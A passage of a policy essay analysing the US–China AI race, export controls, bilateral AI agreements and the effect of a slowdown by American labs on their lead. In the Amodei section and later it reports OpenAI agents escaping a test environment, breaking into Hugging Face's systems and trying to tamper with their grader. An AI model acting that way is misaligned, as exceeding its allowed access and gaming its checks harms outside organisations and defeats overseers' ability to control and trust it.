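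Spending is the weakest of this evidence. Chinese labs have less money and can't buy all the chips they want, so a lab could spend less and still be racing as fast as it can. The plans are better evidence about the government, although public documents wouldn't reveal a secret project. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but warn that it could feel forced to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

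### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks and governance of AI, goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how American companies have used this story. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned it would help China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, including in arguments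 about copyright.

Companies even use the race to argue for opposite policies, Anthropic for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones. Transformer may also be biased, as it discloses, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks.

This history is a good reason to distrust companies that cite China when they want something, but a claim that serves a company's interests can still be true. As far as public evidence shows, "fiction" is a fair word for a state-led Chinese race to superintelligence. But it poorly describes the commercial competition, in which Moonshot briefly came close to the lead.

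The strongest reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's capabilities matter more than its declared aims. *AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch from the time of GPT-4, compares AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. That race had no finish line either, but each country feared an attack whenever it fell behind. Prasad and Welch worry that Xi Jinping might see even a brief Chinese lead as a chance to act against Taiwan. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that American labs had to keep their lead to protect the country from "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

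They are right that American planners can't rely on China's stated aims, because aims can change much faster than chip factories. Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network whether or not any official had asked for that ability. This justifies better defences and close monitoring of Chinese models, but not taking less care with American ones. Chinese planners can also apply the same reasoning to the United States, whose official AI plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". The naval race is a discouraging example too, because it ended in a war. Submarines, which both navies had neglected, mattered more in that war than expected.

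### The race among American companies

The closest competition at the frontier is usually between American companies. Even when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, OpenAI was closer to Anthropic than Moonshot was, and in mid-November the top three developers were all American. If every Chinese lab had shut down, the gap between first and second would have been the same on both dates. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the pressure on the leader would also have been the same, assuming all rivals were equally hostile.

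American labs compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. Arbel and Tokson note that these labs change places on the leaderboards about once a month. A lab that delays a release for more testing is more likely to lose a big customer to another American lab than to DeepSeek.

China still affects this race through politics. The US government could require all the leading American labs to take the same precautions, so that none would lose ground to the others. Fear of China is a main argument against such rules, and it was also a main argument for the failed ban on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a national race gives labs a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Such talk may therefore do most of its harm by leaving American companies free to race each other.

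### Escalation and China's draft export controls

Each government has taken steps that the other could see as hostile. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and his administration tightened the chip controls days before he met Xi in November 2026. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the developing world.

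On October 16, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

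As drafted, these controls are much milder than the American ones. They would do little to slow American labs, which don't depend on Chinese models. They could matter more if Beijing used them to stop Chinese labs from publishing their best weights, or to punish the United States in a trade dispute. That would also move AI towards the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, which Rendall and colleagues say they don't yet see.

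### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced the agreement in a statement, and China's official summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

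Talks resumed under Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now mainly in charge of the subject. They meet often, which helps keep the talks going, but having them in charge also makes it easier to trade safety promises for chips or tariffs.

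In September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both commitments from a White House fact sheet. China's statement also included them. But Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

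Before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The table shows what is known to have been put in writing from their meetings and the 2024 meeting.

| Subject | Summit | In writing? |
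|---|---|---|
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Yes, from both governments |
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September 2026 | Yes, from both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Yes, from both governments |
| Greater cooperation on AI, without details | November 2026 | Yes, in China's account |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | November 2026 | No |

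The agreement on human control of military AI is known from Bessent, who told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. Neither has said which military actions count as "major".

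The incident channel could be more useful than the military promise, because it addresses the misunderstandings behind the security dilemma. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick and believable explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the channel helps only if both sides use it honestly. These agreements also do not limit how fast either country develops AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

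## What a slowdown or pause by American labs would do

A temporary slowdown would probably shrink American labs' lead over China but not eliminate it, provided that Chinese labs stayed short of chips. A complete halt would be riskier, while holding finished models back for longer might not reduce the lead at all. The effect of a slowdown depends largely on how fast Chinese labs could improve on their own, which nobody has measured directly.

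### Amodei's call for pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second reason was an incident at OpenAI in July. During an internal test of hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them.

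Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Then developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need the government's help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei's essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons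 to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

Amodei thinks that until there is such an agreement, the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than the lead, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He expects they could then "militarily dominate democracies", according to a longer quotation in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through tighter export controls and action against distillation.

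Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a five-part law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic has already adopted a version of the speed limit internally, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a post in Michael Parekh's newsletter. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump could still veto such a law.

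Even the first step has proved difficult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, writes that labs have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property. But Amodei relies on the evaluators to show whether a lab that promised to slow down has done so.

### How companies and governments reacted

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within two days, The New Indian Express reports. Sam Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman's two main worries are that people could lose control of AI and that one person or company could gain too much power from it, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports.

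Trump rejected the idea. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The White House has been more open to outside evaluators than to slowing down. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's proposal. Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in the most advanced AI. This isn't surprising, because Amodei asks American companies to restrain themselves and the US government to restrain China. A Chinese official could easily see the call for self-restraint as cover for restraining China.

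Some Western critics also distrust Amodei's motives. Il Foglio describes the plan as a cartel of the largest American companies, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rival companies' support for the plan doesn't answer this criticism, because a cartel benefits all its members. But the companies' motives have no bearing on whether a slowdown would let China take the lead.

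The New Indian Express sees a tension between slowing down and trying to widen the lead. It cites a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a two-player race. In one outcome, the follower speeds up to take advantage of the leader's pause. The preprint finds that greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from doing this, but having fewer chips does not. If so, Amodei gives too little attention to sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. Slowing down and widening the lead are still compatible, because a larger lead gives American labs more time, even if the controls that produce it make an agreement harder to reach.

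### Stopping, capping and delaying

A "slowdown" by American labs could mean that they stop training more capable models, train with less compute, or wait longer before releasing the models they have trained. These policies have different effects on the American lead and on safety.

A halt would stop American progress at the frontier, but Chinese labs could continue to study and distil the models that American companies had already released. If the halt lasted long enough, any Chinese lab able to advance without help would pass the Americans.

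A cap on research compute would slow progress without stopping it. Labs could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers, which would help pay for later research. IFP's estimate is based on processing power growing fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods growing a little more than threefold. If a cap froze research compute at its present level and efficiency kept growing at the same rate, progress would run at slightly less than half its normal speed. In practice it would probably be slower, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

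A delayed release gives testers longer to find dangerous abilities and defenders more time before the public, including criminals, can use them. But it doesn't slow progress inside the labs, and it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

Many safety rules would barely slow anyone. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* points out that the government can require incident reports or clarify companies' liability without slowing progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of safety testing at 0.1–1% of the cost of training. At IFP's growth rate, a lab's effective compute grows 1% in about a day and a half. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to oppose these rules, whatever one thinks of a real slowdown.

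Checking whether a lab is slowing down is much harder than checking whether it has run a test. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement with SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference in American labs, but China is unlikely to let them into its labs.

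### Two arguments that the United States can afford to slow down

According to a December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, limiting American labs' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would eliminate a considerable part of the American lead over China, but probably not all of it. Waiting longer to release models would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it.

This is mainly because Chinese labs gain so much from following American labs. ChinaTalk estimates that following halves their lag. If American labs withhold each new model for another six months, Chinese labs go about six months without new material to learn from. The newsletter essay *America First* makes a similar argument, but describes it as speculation without much evidence.

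ChinaTalk also points out that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up compute costs less than it seems to. By the formula behind IFP's 13-month estimate, a lab that gave up half its compute would fall back by

12 × ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months

Giving up three-quarters would set the lab back about six and a half months. These figures leave out the experiments the lab could no longer run, so the delay would grow if the cut lasted.

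ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose revenue but doesn't think all of it would go to Chinese companies. It also doubts that Chinese labs make up for their lack of chips by finding better methods. There is little reason to expect a lab that can run fewer experiments to make more discoveries.

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October, bases the case on America's larger supply of chips, not on the lag between models. A leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research 1.9 times as fast, so it could spend part of its compute on safety and security and still do research at least as fast as the Chinese lab. If research speed scales with compute in the same way at other levels, an American lab that gave up half its research compute would still be about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart.

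Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them. If China put half its compute into research and one American effort matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for other work. If three American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would fall only to 15.

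More copies are an advantage in the economy, where nine AI workers can often do more than one. The advantage is less certain in cybersecurity. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, but the defenders must protect every important system against an attacker that needs to find only one weakness. More copies may also help little against a better model if only that model can find the weakness.

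Parrack also claims that a slower pace might not delay progress overall, because it would prevent accidents. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. It also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. If more careful work avoided such setbacks, the time saved could make up for a mild slowdown. But a year at half speed would lose six months of progress, more than avoiding the setbacks would save unless they became much worse.

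### A worked example

How much of their lead American labs would lose in a slowdown depends on how much Chinese labs progress by following them. Suppose the true American lead is nine months, measured in months of progress at normal speed. That combines the seven months Epoch AI measured with the two ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models. Suppose also that American labs then work at half speed for a year.

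Let d be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. In the year of the slowdown, American labs make 6 months of progress instead of 12. Chinese labs would normally make 12 months of progress, but the dependent share also runs at half speed, so they make 12 − 6d. This gives

lead after a year = 9 + 6 − (12 − 6d) = 3 + 6d

The table also shows a complete one-year halt, and a year in which American labs work at full speed but wait six more months before releasing each new model.

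| American policy for one year | Lead if d = 0 | Lead if d = ½ | Lead if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Complete halt | China leads by 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Full speed, with releases six months later | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |

If Chinese progress depends entirely on American progress, a halt by American labs doesn't shrink the US lead, because both countries stop. If Chinese progress is fully independent, a one-year halt gives China the lead. A year at half speed leaves the United States ahead in every case considered.

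Public comparisons could easily mislead people about these changes. If American labs released models later and d were one half, their true lead would grow from nine months to 12. But their best unreleased models would be eight months ahead of their released ones instead of two, so the gap the public could see would shrink from seven months to four, and newspapers would report that China was catching up.

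A slowdown would distort the usual measure in the opposite direction, because each month of lag would represent less progress. In the half-speed example with d at one half, the true lead falls to six months of progress at the original pace. The slowed American labs would have taken 12 months to make that progress, so the measured lag would be 12 months, and the American lead would appear to have grown from nine.

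### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

Two rough calculations suggest that d is now around one half. IFP estimates that distillation removes about half of the 13-month lead that American labs' extra compute should give them. If Chinese labs always close the same fraction of the gap by following American labs, half of any change in American speed carries over to China.

Parrack's figure for research speed gives almost the same answer. A Chinese lab doing research at 1/1.9 of the American speed should make about 53% as much progress each month. But Chinese labs have stayed roughly the same distance behind since 2023, so following American labs would have to account for the other 47%. Both calculations start from estimates of compute that could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

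Blocking distillation would still help the United States, even though it would reduce this share. If perfect American defences increased China's lag from nine months to 15 and reduced d to zero, a year at half speed would shorten the lead by the full six months, but American labs would still be nine months ahead. Without the defences, they would be six months ahead after the same slowdown.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, also argue that the gap under a slowdown matters more than the gap today. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own compute, staff and data, and those derived from the United States. Among the latter they include smuggled chips as well as distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage. That makes sense for judging what the US government could take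 away, but it would give too high a value for d. Smuggled chips would run just as fast if Anthropic slowed down.

The share probably also varies with the kind of model. In *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that defences against distillation should mainly affect updates between flagship models. These updates depend on post-training, where data from stronger models helps most. Flagship models need large pretraining runs, so limits on compute affect them more. An American slowdown might therefore soon delay Chinese updates but have much less effect on the next flagship.

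Some direct evidence suggests that d is above zero. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's design. The reports come from unnamed people and don't specify how long a delay the safeguards caused, so we can't determine from them whether d is one tenth or one half.

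### Why following helps less near the frontier

The table holds d fixed, but d should fall as Chinese labs catch up, because they will have less left to copy, and nothing once they have drawn level.

Suppose half of a Chinese lab's present speed comes from its own work and half from following American labs. Its own work continues at the same rate, but the gain from following shrinks in proportion to the gap, so following helps half as much when the gap falls from nine months to four and a half. The next table shows what happens if American labs stay at half speed for three years.

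| Time since the slowdown began | American lead | Chinese speed, compared with normal | Share of Chinese progress from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.0 months | 100% | 50% |
| 1 year | 4.6 months | 76% | 34% |
| 2 years | 2.4 months | 63% | 21% |
| 3 years | 1.2 months | 57% | 12% |

The lead shrinks faster in the first year than it did with a fixed d, because Chinese labs can still learn from everything American labs have already released. But China never passes the United States in this example. As the gap closes, Chinese labs slow towards the pace of their own research, which is no faster than that of the slowed American labs.

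So the result depends on how fast Chinese labs could progress on their own. At 70% of their current pace, they would catch up in a little over two years and then pull ahead. At the 53% implied by Parrack's figure, catching up would take more than four years. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would catch up in about a year even at 50% of their current pace.

There is some historical support for the idea that copying gets a follower close to the leader but not ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an argument in Chris Miller's *Chip War* that the Soviet Union ensured it would stay in second place by ordering engineers to copy American chips exactly. Chinese AI labs do far more original research than those engineers did, as the newsletter acknowledges. Mowshowitz accepts that China might catch up, but he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows if it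 is judged by whether China would then push the frontier much further.

### What could make a slowdown more dangerous

The Chinese government could respond by putting much of the country's compute into one project. Parrack considers the possibility that China would do this and the United States couldn't. Suppose a pooled project had three times as much compute as the best Chinese lab has now. If research speed rises with compute as Parrack estimates, the project would do research about 1.75 times as fast as that lab. In the example above, it would catch up with the slowed American labs after about 15 months.

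That is a serious objection to a long slowdown that can't be reversed, but a weaker one to slowing for a few months, because pooling would take time. By the same calculation, pooling would eventually cut the American lead from nine months to about two even if American labs kept going at full speed. The best protection is to watch for signs of pooling and make it possible to end the slowdown quickly.

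Export controls could also fail. Much of the argument for slowing assumes that China will stay short of chips, but until the November rule China was renting many of its best ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. According to the article, the new rule could extend the US lead by another six months if the Commerce Department enforces it.

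A year at half speed would shorten the American lead by the same six months if Chinese developers gained nothing from following American ones. An effective rule could therefore roughly offset a one-year slowdown, although a lead in compute doesn't convert exactly into a lead in capability. But if officials approve most of the licences, American labs would be slowing down without this protection.

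Chinese companies also have ways around the rule. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that middlemen might rent capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and that many Nvidia H200 chips are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to have large stockpiles. These could keep them going for a while, but Tencent's president has already said the company will train its models more slowly and delay updates. A slowdown by American labs in 2027 would be better timed for the United States than one after Chinese companies had adapted.

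Opponents of any slowdown often say that even a few months could decide the race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as arguing that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". The argument is strongest if AI can soon do most AI research itself, because whoever reached that point first could improve their AI so quickly that a follower never caught up.

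Suppose that American labs need 12 more months at full speed to reach a given level of capability, or 24 at half speed. Chinese labs start nine months behind, so they would need 21 months at their normal speed. If they could keep up that speed without American help, they would reach that level three months before the slowed American labs. If half of their speed came from following American labs, as in the second table, they would still be more than two months behind when the American labs reached it.

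A short slowdown carries less risk. If American labs returned to full speed after one year, they would need 18 months in total and would arrive first in both cases. But these dates are much less certain than they look, because nobody knows how much more progress is needed before AI can take over the research, or whether that will happen at a clear point. Self-improvement is also Amodei's main reason for slowing down, and reaching it first would do a country little good if its labs then lost control of the result.

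The American lead could also disappear through theft. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or a lab's methods overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study that found American labs weren't on track to protect themselves against a government. The risk of theft makes long delays before release less attractive, since a lab would have to protect more valuable secrets for longer. Evaluators with employee-like access would also be new targets for spies.

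Parrack argues that the risk of theft is a reason to slow down, because labs need time to improve their security. That is convincing only if they use the time for security. Stolen weights also wouldn't give China the chips to run many copies or to train the next model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which Chinese developers steal both weights and methods but never fully close the gap.

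### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's limit is hard to apply without knowing how much of the lead American labs may safely use. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that American policies implicitly treat a larger lead as always better. If so, no lead will ever be large enough to trigger the promised slowdown.

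Anthropic's *2028* essay favours democracies having a lead of 12 to 24 months. That figure is a target, not a limit on how much of their lead they may give up. Taken literally, it would rule out any slowdown that reduced the present nine-month lead, which can't be what Amodei means.

Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Americans see China's plentiful electricity, its engineers or its popular open models and conclude that it is about to overtake them, though none of these would quickly make up for its shortage of advanced chips. This explains why measurements of China's lag have so little influence on the debate. But fear of China is partly justified, because a pooled Chinese project or a failure of export controls could change the situation within a year or two.

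Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A country could have the better model for mathematics while its rival had better drones or used AI in more factories. A lead matters for security when it lets one side do something its rival can't prevent or recover from, such as disabling the rival's power grid. By this standard, the United States might need no lead in some abilities and a large one in cyber defence.

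A larger American lead can also be dangerous, because Chinese leaders could see it as their last chance to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

It would be more useful to start from the planned slowdown and work out what lead it requires. In the first example, a year at half speed shortens the American lead by at most six months. Keeping at least three months in reserve would therefore require a nine-month lead if none of China's progress depends on American progress, and a six-month lead if half of it does throughout the year (d = 0.5). On these figures, the United States could slow down now and keep that reserve. It couldn't keep the same reserve through a full year's halt unless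 at least half of Chinese progress depended on American progress throughout, which is unlikely as China gets closer.

That margin is thin, because estimates of the current lag vary by several months. A sensible plan would turn Amodei's limit into a rule that people could check. American labs would work at the slower speed for a few months at a time and return to full speed if tests of the best Chinese models at each stage showed that the lead had fallen below a level chosen in advance.

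### Whether OpenAI's setbacks moved the gap

OpenAI's troubles in September 2026 are the closest so far to a test of a slowdown. It had to pause training because of its agents' behaviour, and at the end of the month it cancelled a model release over safety concerns. According to Parrack, these and other setbacks delayed it by weeks to months.

China did not catch up as a result of the setbacks. Tom's Hardware reports that around that time the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. By late November, Epoch AI had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI soon recovered, and by mid-November its newest model ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index.

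This is very weak evidence about a slowdown by all American labs. Anthropic, Google and Meta carried on, so the American frontier kept moving while OpenAI was delayed. Chinese labs that lost an OpenAI model to learn from could turn to Claude instead. The interruptions were also too short for their full effect on Chinese training to appear by November, and Chinese labs were meanwhile dealing with new chip rules and stronger defences against distillation. The episode suggests only that one leading American lab would be unlikely to give China the lead by stopping for a few weeks.

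A slowdown of three months or more at several American labs would be a much better test of how much Chinese labs' progress depends on following American ones. If it depends on this as much as IFP and ChinaTalk think, Chinese labs that rely heavily on American models should begin to release weaker updates some months later. ByteDance, which has banned distillation of outside models, should slow down less.
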